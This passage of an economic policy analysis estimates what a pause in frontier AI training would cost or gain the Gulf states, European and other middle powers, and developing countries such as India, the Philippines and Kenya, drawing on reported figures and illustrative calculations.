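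The loss on an unfinished training site depends on how far the work has gone. In Van Nieuwerburgh's typical 200-megawatt campus, everything except the computing equipment costs $2.6 billion. An owner who had finished the buildings but not ordered the servers would have invested that much, while one who had only announced the project would have lost almost nothing. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* describes the clearest case of capacity meant for new models, Humain's promise of at least 50 megawatts for the Canadian developer Cohere.

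The table compares these sums with the size of each country's state funds and economy. It assumes that Abu Dhabi's state funds hold about $1.7 trillion, the PIF $900 billion and the QIA $550 billion. It also assumes that prewar GDP was about $570 billion in the UAE, $1.3 trillion in Saudi Arabia and $220 billion in Qatar.

| | Stage | Sum | Share of state funds | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
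| UAE: MGX's gain on Anthropic shares | Held, on paper | $20 billion | 1% | 4% |
| UAE: first 200 megawatts of the campus | Built | $6 billion | 0.4% | 1% |
| UAE: next 800 megawatts | Under way | $24 billion | 1% | 4% |
| UAE: remaining 4 gigawatts | Announced | $120–200 billion | 7–12% | 21–35% |
| Saudi Arabia: Aramco's cash and new loans for Humain | Committed | $3.3 billion | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain's 3 gigawatts | Announced | $90–150 billion | 10–17% | 7–12% |
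| Qatar: Brookfield partnership | Announced | $20 billion | 4% | 9% |

A government that cancels a large announced project keeps the money and loses only the profit beyond what that money would earn elsewhere. If the UAE's next 800 megawatts would have earned 10 percent a year and the same $24 billion would earn 7 percent elsewhere, canceling costs $720 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. The gain on Anthropic shares is a better guide to what the UAE could lose quickly. It equals about 6 percent of Mubadala's assets at the end of 2024, and a fifth of the $100 billion that MGX hopes to manage, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

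### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. According to Epoch AI, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. In its October forecast, the IMF assumes that the strait will reopen in March 2027 and that conditions will be roughly normal by October 2027.

The IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent in 2026, five percentage points worse than it forecast in July, Xinhua reports. It expects double-digit contractions in Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Iraq. CSIS cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged war could reduce the UAE's GDP by about 5 percent. Each of these losses is far larger than a pause would probably cost the same country in a year.

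High oil prices have helped the Gulf states less than one might expect. The IMF assumes an average price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026, up 41 percent. At that price, a country earns less from oil than before if its export volume falls by more than 29 percent (1 − 1/1.41). Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some oil by pipeline to ports outside the Strait of Hormuz, but Qatar has no such route for its liquefied gas.

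Iran also attacked data centers. In March its drones damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE's location. Satellite images from July showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Arabic.

The war delayed and changed AI projects but doesn't seem to have ended any of the big ones. The German broadcaster DW reports that the blockade held up hardware deliveries, and The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reports that investors were putting off decisions in the spring. The UAE will probably spread its 5-gigawatt campus across the country, four people familiar with the plans told Reuters, and officials are considering putting some of it underground (*UAE revises AI data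 center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 said work was going as planned. Its data center company, Khazna, aimed to have the first 200 megawatts running in the fourth quarter of 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah reports, but in early December it had only finished the buildings and was starting to test them. Brookfield confirmed that its Qatari partnership would go ahead.

### Does the war make AI more or less attractive?

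Soliman argues that the Gulf states will stick with AI because it is central to their plans for life after oil. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology. Soliman also notes that South Korea and Taiwan built up strategic industries while under threat. These examples are encouraging but selective, and neither country was trying to attract foreign companies just after missiles had hit those companies' buildings there.

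There are signs of strain. Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors, and Aramco's investment means the PIF no longer has to fund the company alone. Foreign companies can also be harder to persuade than governments. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's giant projects could become high-tech real estate without servers.

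So far, lower income seems to have led these governments to seek partners rather than abandon their plans. Lower income could also make a pause easier to accept, because a government short of cash may welcome a reason to postpone a $100 billion project. But shares it can sell are more useful in a crisis, and a pause would lower their price just when the government might need the money.

### Would they join, or shelter developers who don't?

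None of the three governments is likely to decide on a pause without Washington. In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that this year the Trump administration let G42 and some other companies buy advanced chips without asking for approval each time. The administration could withdraw that permission. The Gulf also needs American help with air defense. By May 6, according to Soliman, defenses had stopped about 93 percent of Iran's missiles and 95 percent of its drones, but about 400 got through.

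The war has strained this relationship. CSIS reports that advisers in Gulf capitals are asking whether siding with the United States made them safer or made them targets, and it expects the Gulf states to seek more independence. But China would be a poor substitute as a chip supplier because Huawei makes so few chips.

Personal interests could also affect whether the UAE joined a pause. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42 and chairs MGX. He would probably have a large say in the decision, and his companies would bear much of the cost of a pause.

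If the Gulf states stayed out of a pause, they could attract developers who wanted to keep training. They have money, land and cheap energy, and a site would not have to be huge. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, 200 megawatts could run some 140,000 H100s. At the pace assumed earlier for the draft treaty's chip limit, these chips would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs in about two hours and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over a week. Withdrawing export licenses would block new chips but would not switch off the ones already there.

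A very large site would be hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. At full size, the UAE campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). A 200-megawatt site would be easier to conceal, especially if the UAE moves data centers underground and into mountains to protect them from Iran. Inspectors would then depend more on site access and chip delivery records.

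The Gulf states' American assets may be the strongest deterrent keeping them from cheating on a pause. To take invented numbers, suppose a developer offered the UAE $5 billion a year to host forbidden training, and there was a 50 percent chance that the United States would find out and freeze $50 billion of Emirati AI investments. The expected loss would be $25 billion, five times the annual payment. Because so much of its AI wealth is in the United States, the UAE has more to lose from cheating than a country with no such investments.

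If a treaty let the Gulf states run and sell existing models, they would keep much of the AI business they are building. They would probably still worry about inspections, because the inspectors' register of data centers and chips would also be a list of targets. Iran has already published its own list of 29 technology sites in the region, and the Gulf states would want to know who could see the register.

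## Would a pause cost Europe and other middle powers little?

A short pause would probably cost the European Union, Britain and Canada little, because they earn little from the AI boom. They are middle powers, meaning states with economic or technical weight but no AI developers to match the leading American or Chinese ones. A ten-year pause could cost them a good deal more, because their companies would spend those years waiting for better foreign models. None of the three has called for a pause, and the British government has rejected a proposed ban on superintelligence.

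### Developers, chips and investment

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the EU's share of the world's AI compute at 5 percent, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. A list of known chip clusters puts the October 2025 total for the six other members of the G7 at the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. These totals must be far too low, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.74 million by the end of that year, so the percentage shares are probably a better guide.

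Investment is small too. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States, $4.5 billion in Britain and less than $3 billion each in Canada and France, according to Stanford's AI Index. If the EU's spending on data centers, like its compute, is a fifteenth of the US total of $840 billion, it comes to about $56 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of the EU's GDP. If three quarters of that goes on imports, as in the United States, a pause that ended all this spending would directly cost the EU less than 0.1 percent of GDP. The Netherlands has more at stake because of ASML, but even a strict halt might cost it only about 0.4 percent of GDP.

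Europe's best-known AI developer is Mistral, in Paris. Investors valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025, when ASML became its largest shareholder. Anthropic raised about six times that amount in its share sale in November 2026. Cohere, the leading Canadian developer, was worth about $7 billion in late 2025. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's best AI labs, but the profits go to its American parent. A halt to training would threaten some very well-paid jobs in London but would have little effect on Britain's GDP.

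### American shares in European savings

European stock markets are less exposed to AI than American ones, but European savers have invested in the American boom. *The AI boom*, a European Central Bank (ECB) blog post by Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), estimates that euro area households have about €440 billion in US technology shares. They hold most of these shares through investment funds, and many may not realize how much of their money is in a few companies.

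Insurers and pension funds also have large holdings, but press accounts of the ECB post disagree about the amount. The Catalan newspaper Ara puts it at about €200 billion, while *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts* says it roughly equals the households' €440 billion. Together, households, insurers and pension funds would hold between €640 billion and €880 billion, or about 4 to 5.5 percent of euro area GDP. If these shares lost 30 percent of their value, Europeans would lose wealth equal to 1.2 to 1.7 percent of GDP. At the earlier rate of 4 cents for every dollar lost, their spending would fall by less than 0.1 percent of GDP a year.

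Much of that loss would reverse recent gains. Euro area holdings of US shares quadrupled in a decade, and about 70 percent of the increase came from rising prices rather than new purchases, according to *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets* (Baudino, Bosio and colleagues, 2026). The household figure dates from the third quarter of 2025, so the amount at risk has probably changed since.

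A wider panic would be worse. Andersson and colleagues warn that funds might have to sell other assets to repay their investors, and that European shares have usually fallen when American ones did. Asia Business Daily reports an ECB estimate that a severe shock to private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks, could cost euro area pension funds 5 to 6 percent of their total assets. AI companies increasingly borrow from private credit funds, though the ECB was not modeling a pause.

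Some middle powers have much more at stake. Norway has no frontier developer, but its sovereign wealth fund is worth around $2 trillion, roughly four times the country's GDP. If a tenth of the fund is in the big US technology companies and their shares fall by 30 percent, Norway loses wealth equal to 12 percent of GDP. The government normally spends about 3 percent of the fund each year, so its budget would eventually lose about 0.4 percent of GDP a year. Canada's largest pension fund is also exposed, with almost half its assets in the United States in 2025.

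### Waiting for better imported models

In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, Soares and Jahangir (2026) call this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. The new strategy depends on foreign companies continuing to supply better models, which a pause would prevent.

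The EU's GDP is about $21 trillion. If models nobody has trained yet would add 0.25 percent to its national income each year, as in the earlier US example, a pause would leave that income about $50 billion lower after one year, $160 billion after three and $525 billion after ten. The ten-year figure is more than six times Taiwan's estimated yearly loss under a strict halt, but a much smaller share of GDP.

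The loss might take years to appear because European companies adopt AI slowly. Only about a fifth of EU businesses with ten or more employees used it in 2025. Suppose a company takes two years to adopt a new model, and a two-year pause begins in 2027. The company spends 2027 and 2028 adopting models released in 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't notice the pause. In 2029 and 2030 it has no new models to adopt, and by then the government that signed the treaty might have left office.

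### The Oxford case for building at the frontier

A pause could also take away these countries' chance to build frontier AI themselves. Abecassis and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping that chance. They argue that countries without frontier models must either rely on foreign suppliers, who can raise prices, copy sensitive data or cut off access, or avoid foreign AI and fall behind in business, science and war. They propose a partnership of middle powers that would train frontier models together, somewhat as European countries built Airbus.

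The argument for pooling compute depends on countries being able to share the cost of training a model, which is the same however many people use it. Inference costs grow with the number of users, so each country has to pay for its own. A leading training run is projected to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. Ten countries splitting both costs equally would each pay about $2.7 billion, not including salaries and experiments.

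Some of the hardware exists or is on order. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU plans to have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Even if all five open on time, their 500,000 chips would be a modest fleet. OpenAI already had the equivalent of more than 1.5 million H100s in 2025, although the gigafactories' chips would be newer and faster than H100s.

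The projected training costs may also be too low. The authors call their method unreliable and note that Amodei expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own estimate for that year. They don't think the partnership has to match American spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less. But coming close might not be enough if the aim is to stop depending on the leaders.

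The claim about talent is weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited people who list "machine learning" as a subject on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. A French scientist who has worked in California for 20 years would count toward the 87, and the figure doesn't show how many such people would move back. Ranking by citations also favors older researchers, who may not know how to train today's models.

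### Could a pause help them catch up?

A pause could make the Oxford plan much cheaper if everyone could advance to the same ceiling. Without a pause, the cost of reaching the frontier rises every year, whereas the cost of reaching a ceiling fixed at the 2026 level would fall as training methods improved. The table combines the projected costs with the earlier estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year.

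| Year | Leading training run without a pause | Run that matches the 2026 frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.15 billion | $1.15 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $0.38 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $0.13 billion |

By 2028, catching up would cost about a fiftieth as much as it would without a pause, so Mistral might catch up without a partnership. Customers could then choose among several suppliers, and a country that ran a model on its own chips would not have to worry about losing access. That worry is reasonable after the brief US ban on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

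The treaty would have this effect only if it capped AI capability at the leaders' level and let lagging countries buy chips and keep improving their training methods. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would do almost the opposite. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's training limit in about three hours, and the research ban would stop much of the work that makes catching up cheaper. The ban might even cover LawZero, a nonprofit run by Yoshua Bengio that is trying to develop a safer kind of AI. Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million in September.

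A freeze in place would make middle powers more dependent on American and Chinese companies, which would own the only frontier models that anyone could legally run. Even under a common ceiling, middle powers would still depend on imported hardware. The Oxford plan assumes that its members can keep buying chips from the United States.

### What the governments have said

On September 21, 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal led by Norway and Finland. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore among the signatories at launch, but not Britain or France. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work toward an international institution that could convene states when AI passes "capability thresholds".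 Such an institution could one day lead to a pause, but the appeal does not propose limits on training. The UAE also signed, despite its large stakes in frontier developers.

The EU's wording goes a little further. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises to bring the main frontier companies together to discuss how Europe can support their efforts "to pace the frontier", which leaves the companies to decide how fast development goes.

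Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a "technology stability board", modeled on the body that coordinates financial regulators. According to paNOW's *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, did not directly answer when asked at a conference in Montreal whether AI poses an existential risk. He said that "we take all the risks seriously", that such warnings were not new and that Canada had already taken a lot of action. In November Canada also joined France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promises common evaluation methods and independent checks. Mistral and Cohere also signed, so they presumably saw little threat to their own plans.

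British politicians have come closest to debating a ban. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. More than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach.

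By November 30, Burnham sounded more worried. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He called for an international "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control, with independent checks on developers and prompt reports of incidents, but the plan did not include a pause.

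### Why low costs have not led to support

A low cost removes one reason to oppose a pause, but a government also needs a reason to support it. Some officials still hope their country will join the leading AI countries. Narayan (2026), Britain's AI minister, told parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that Britain should develop the most advanced AI and not be a country that "watches the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". A minister who believes this will count a pause as a large loss, even if Britain earns little from frontier AI now.

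Others suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. paNOW reports that France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said calls for a slowdown serve US AI companies. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". This is a fair objection to a freeze that holds each company at its current level, but it is much weaker against a common ceiling, which would help Cohere catch up.

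Fear of US retaliation may also discourage middle powers from supporting a pause. European countries and Canada rely on the United States for defense and chips, and at the UN in September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Suppose a pause is worth 5 percent of a year's income to a middle power, but the country's support raises the chance of a pause by only 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit of speaking out is then 0.005 percent of income. If speaking out also brings a 10 percent chance of US trade penalties worth 0.1 percent of income, the expected cost is 0.01 percent, so the country does better by staying silent. If 20 such countries acted together and raised the chance of a pause by 5 percentage points, each could expect a benefit of 0.25 percent of income, which would outweigh the penalties.

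Governments rarely admit to this fear, so it is hard to tell how much it affects their decisions. The fear did not stop 20 countries from asking for a possible new international institution the day before Trump rejected the idea. It may have kept them from asking for more, or they may not have wanted a pause. Britain could test this when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, but the G20 works by consensus, so a limit on training could get into the Manchester Compact only if Trump agreed to it.

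## Which developing countries would lose from a pause, and which would gain?

The Philippines might gain from a pause, and India could too, because both countries sell office work that later AI systems may be able to do more cheaply. The poorest countries would probably notice little at first, since most of their people don't yet use the internet, let alone today's best models. A long pause would cost them more by delaying better tutoring, medical advice and help for farmers. But these countries also have the least protection if an AI system causes a disaster. (Southeast Asian countries that export AI hardware would lose some of that income as well.)

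### Software and call centers in India and the Philippines

Companies in India and the Philippines write software, answer customers' calls and process paperwork for foreign clients, most of them American. The Philippine industry's revenue equaled 8.2 percent of GDP in 2024, according to AMRO, a research organization that monitors East Asian economies. The industry accounted for about 64 percent of the country's services exports. Contact centers and related back-office services employed 89 percent of its workers, and AI chatbots threaten this part of the industry most directly.

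India's industry is larger but does more software work. The industry contributes nearly 7 percent of GDP, according to *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), a report from the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog. Business Standard puts the industry's exports at $246 billion in the year to March 2026, or about 6 percent of GDP.

| | Philippines (2025) | India (year to March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
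| Revenue | $40 billion | $315 billion |
| Growth in revenue | 6% | 6% |
| Workers | 1.89 million | 5.95 million |
| Growth in workers | 4% | 2% |
| Share of all workers in the country | about 4% | about 1% |

These revenue figures overstate what each country earns, because companies spend some of the money on foreign software and equipment. The overstatement should be smaller than for chips or servers, since wages are the main cost. But foreigners own most Philippine contact centers and take their profits abroad.

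Both industries are still hiring. India's five largest IT companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026 (Business Standard, *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*, 2026), though that is only about 1 percent of their combined workforce. One of the five, HCLTech, added 6,450 employees from July to September, and its hires included 6,136 recent graduates (Free Press Journal, *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter*, 2026). The graduate hiring is mildly reassuring, because many people expect AI to take entry-level jobs first.

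Sales were less encouraging. In the same three months, revenue grew by 2.3 percent at HCLTech, 1.2 percent at Infosys and 0.5 percent at TCS, and did not grow at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). NITI Aayog attributes the industry's slowdown partly to AI-led automation, and also to a weak world economy and stronger competition.

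Philippine hiring has slowed more clearly. According to figures in IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), the workforce grew by 8 percent in 2023 and 4 percent in 2025, and the industry association forecasts growth of less than 3 percent for 2026. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that in July the association cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The bottom of that range is below the number employed in 2025.

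AI may not be the main reason for the cut. Reaching 2.14 million would take growth of about 4 percent a year, close to the 2025 rate. The economist JC Punongbayan therefore argues in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the association was partly correcting an over-optimistic target. Revenue per worker also rose by only 3 percent between 2022 and 2025, from about $20,700 to $21,300, which is less than US inflation. If AI were already replacing many workers, revenue per remaining worker would probably have risen much more, unless clients had negotiated lower prices.

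### Two counts of call center workers

Call center employment worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Headcount fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, but in none of the previous 62, going back to 2009. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Since then, they have stalled or declined while other office jobs kept growing.

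Philippine contact centers are still adding jobs, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). Their association counted 1.62 million full-time employees in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, and it expects 1.73 million in 2026. The association's president said this growth counters the idea that AI displaces workers.

The two counts use different kinds of data. Revelio builds its estimates largely from public online profiles in which people list their jobs, and adjusts for groups that post fewer of them. It can therefore follow people between employers, but could miscount agents who have no profile or don't update it. The Philippine figures come from the industry, which wants to reassure clients and recruits. They could also miss some losses, because Philippine law lets employers put staff on "floating status", without work, for up to six months before formally dismissing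 them. Ammachchi reports allegations that one company, TTEC, did this to at least 1,500 people.

Both counts could still be right if work is moving to the Philippines from elsewhere. The World Bank estimates that the country has roughly 40 percent of the world's customer service workers, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). Suppose the world had 100 call center workers at the peak, 40 of them Filipino. If Philippine contact centers grew by 11 percent over the next two years, as the whole Philippine industry did, they would now employ about 44. With the world total down to 94.7, the number of workers elsewhere would have fallen from 60 to about 50, or by around 16 percent. The true fall would be smaller if Revelio also counts workers in companies' own call centers, because the Philippines has a smaller share of those.

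Neither count isolates the effect of AI. Punongbayan notes that Philippine hiring might have been faster without it, and Revelio's evidence rests only on timing. A bill in Congress and proposals from the US communications regulator also threaten these jobs because they would discourage companies from sending calls abroad, and a pause would not affect either.

### Which jobs could a pause protect?

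A pause would protect only the jobs that existing AI models can't do but later ones could. Suppose a country has 100 outsourcing jobs. Existing models could do 20 of them, later models could do another 30, and the other 50 are safe. Employers automate the first 20 over five years, at four a year. Without a pause, the later models arrive after two years, and employers then automate the next 30 at six a year. A five-year pause delays those models until the end of year 7.

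| End of year | Jobs left without a pause | Jobs left with a five-year pause | Jobs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| 5 | 62 | 80 | 18 |
| 7 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| 12 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The pause gives 30 workers five more years each, or 150 years of work. If existing models could replace 40 workers and later ones only 10 more, the pause would preserve 50 years of work instead. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the job today's AI can already do.

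The evidence is mixed on whether current AI can replace outsourced workers. Companies have good reason to automate calls, since people charge $2 to $10 per call and an AI agent would cost pennies. But *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that several companies that dismissed their call center staff soon had to rehire them, and concludes that the technology isn't good enough yet. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026), however, reports that automation is starting to replace some tasks. In the World Bank's survey, two thirds of Philippine companies exporting digital services were using AI, but only a quarter had seen their mix of jobs change. Many of those companies are probably still learning what their current tools can do, and a pause would give them time to find out.

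A pause could even speed up the loss of the first 20 jobs. If developers moved idle training chips to inference, as in the earlier example, AI agents would become cheaper to run, and an employer who couldn't justify replacing a Filipino worker at today's prices might then do so.

The gain for the Philippines could still be large. If 70 percent of the industry's revenue stays in the country, the industry accounts for about 5.7 percent of GDP (0.082 × 0.70). Saving 30 percent of its jobs would then preserve about 1.7 percent of GDP in the best year. The net gain would be smaller, because without a pause most people who lost these jobs would find other work. If they produced half as much in their new jobs, the pause would be worth about 0.9 percent of GDP. Revelio's data suggest that the new work would often pay less. Half of the call center workers who change jobs in middle-income countries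 move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Only 10.8 percent move to technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher.

AI also makes some of these workers more valuable. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved the most. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI could make it easier to trade labor across borders by removing language barriers. If she is right, offshore workers could lose out on some new contracts under a pause. But the assistant in the study used a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, so a pause would leave most of this benefit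 in place.

### What would it mean to leapfrog?

Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of development that richer countries went through. Many Kenyans got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline or a bank account. In 2007 a Kenyan phone company launched M-Pesa, which lets people send money by text message. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted about 2 percent of Kenyan households out of poverty. Supporters hope AI will do something similar where teachers, doctors and farm advisers are scarce. Kose and Stamm mention chat apps that help small farmers identify crop diseases and decide when to apply fertilizer.

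Kenya gained from M-Pesa by finding a new use for existing technology, and a country could do the same with today's AI during a pause. The mobile money service ran on cheap phones with text messaging, which was already old technology in 2007. M-Pesa is therefore a less helpful precedent for opponents of a pause than it first appears.

Some of the best evidence comes from schools. In mid-2024, World Bank researchers ran a randomized trial in Benin City, Nigeria, of a six-week after-school English program for first-year senior secondary students. The students used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, with teachers guiding them. Those offered the program scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who weren't, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The researchers estimated that the improvement on their full test equaled 1.5 to 2 years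 of ordinary schooling, though that figure depends as much on how little students usually learn in a year as on the effect of the tutoring.

The comparison group in Benin City got no after-school lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of AI, extra study time and teachers' attention. After-school lessons with textbooks instead of AI would probably have produced some of the improvement.

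In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested a program that used GPT-4o, another 2024 model, to check clinicians' decisions during patients' visits and warn them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with some clinicians using the program and others working without it. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the program made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterward, so the study did not establish that fewer errors led to better health. OpenAI also had an interest in the result.

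### Newer models or better connections?

The gains in Benin City and Nairobi came from models that companies could keep running under most designs for a pause. The schools and clinics needed computers, electricity, a reliable connection and staff who knew how to use the software. Many places lack all four. Kose and Stamm report that only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022, and that these countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's data center capacity in mid-2025.

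In an invented country, a quarter of the people are online, and AI raises their income by 4 percent. If everyone earned the same beforehand, national income rises by 1 percent. Better models that raised the gain for people online to 5 percent would bring the national gain to 1.25 percent. Connecting another quarter of the population, with the same models, would bring it to 2 percent. In this example, extending the network would add four times as much to national income as waiting for the next model.

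Newer models might still help in ways that better connections can't. Many African and Asian languages have little written text online, and AI tends to perform worse in them. A farmer who can't read needs a system that understands speech in the local dialect. Newer models can also be cheaper to use. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), reports that the cost of using some frontier models has fallen by more than 99 percent. Part of that fall came from newer models that do the same work with less computation, and a strict pause would slow those improvements.

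A treaty could leave room for adapting models to local languages. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the text. Adapting a model with 8 billion parameters to a billion tokens of Hausa or Tagalog would therefore take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows runs up to 10²² FLOP without approval, about 200 times as much. Kose and Stamm favor this kind of "small AI", which can run on phones with a weak connection and needs far less investment than a frontier model. Finding enough good text and recordings would be harder than staying under the compute limit.

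### Estimates by country income

The World Bank and the IMF expect rich countries to gain more from AI than poor ones. AI could change about 40 percent of jobs in emerging and developing economies and only 26 percent in low-income countries, well below the share in advanced economies. AI can improve or replace fewer jobs in countries where most people farm or sell goods in markets.

Kose and Stamm calculated three scenarios for productivity growth from 2026 through 2039. They assumed that every group of countries gets the same boost, which they call especially optimistic for developing countries, and that any rise in productivity increases output directly. They left out the time and investment that adoption takes. The fourth column below shows the result for a country that gets only half the boost.

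| World Bank scenario | Extra growth per year | Income gain by the end of 2039 | Income gain with half the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of published estimates | 0.6 points | 9% | 4% |
| Optimistic | 1.0 point | 15% | 7% |
| Repeat of the best decade on record | 1.9 points | 30% | 14% |

In 2025 Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF estimated that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double its effect in low-income countries. Their model accounts for how many jobs AI can affect, how well prepared each country is and whether it has access to the technology. Barhoumi and colleagues point out that the model does not explicitly include how slowly institutions and companies change, which might widen the gap further.

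A pause would therefore reduce growth somewhat in poor countries but could stop them from falling further behind rich ones. Suppose a poor country's income per person is 10 percent of a rich country's. In the first scenario, where the poor country gets half the boost, its income rises by 4 percent but slips to about 9.6 percent of the rich country's. Without any AI gains, the ratio stays at 10 percent and the poor country forgoes the 4 percent increase. Most finance ministers would prefer the higher income. Relative income matters more to a country that competes with rich ones for factories, doctors or engineers.

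That competition could become harder. Barhoumi and colleagues describe a December 2025 workshop where about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff discussed two futures in which AI can do a wide range of mental and physical work by the early 2030s. The participants expected cheap robots to bring factories back to rich countries, making it harder for developing countries to grow through exports as South Korea and China did. They also expected migration to rich countries to decline because those countries would need fewer workers. Less migration would also hurt the Philippines, where money sent home by workers abroad is the largest source of foreign exchange, ahead of outsourcing.

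By this account, a country that hopes to grow by making clothes or assembling electronics has a reason to want a pause. That reason is weakened by the fact that factories could automate with ordinary industrial robots even during a pause, and the workshop assumed rapid technical progress without testing whether it would happen. But for a country like Bangladesh, which has about four million garment workers, a few extra decades of factory jobs would be worth far more than earlier access to newer AI models.

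### Development and unequal access

Governments of developing countries mostly complain that they have too little AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that AI governance must include ensuring access for everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money are scarcest. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 sponsors, that called for helping developing countries build AI capacity. African governments and companies meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

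A government with these aims could object that a pause protects rich countries from a danger they created, while poor countries give up the benefits. Countries that have barely begun to industrialize make a similar objection to emissions limits in climate talks. The objection is strongest against a freeze in place, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let companies keep using models that had already passed the training limit. Nearly all of those models come from a few countries. India would have to stop well short of the best of them, yet its government has arranged access for researchers and start-ups to more than 30,000 AI chips, enough to pass the limit in less than a day. India would probably find this division as unfair as the one the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes between states with and without nuclear weapons.

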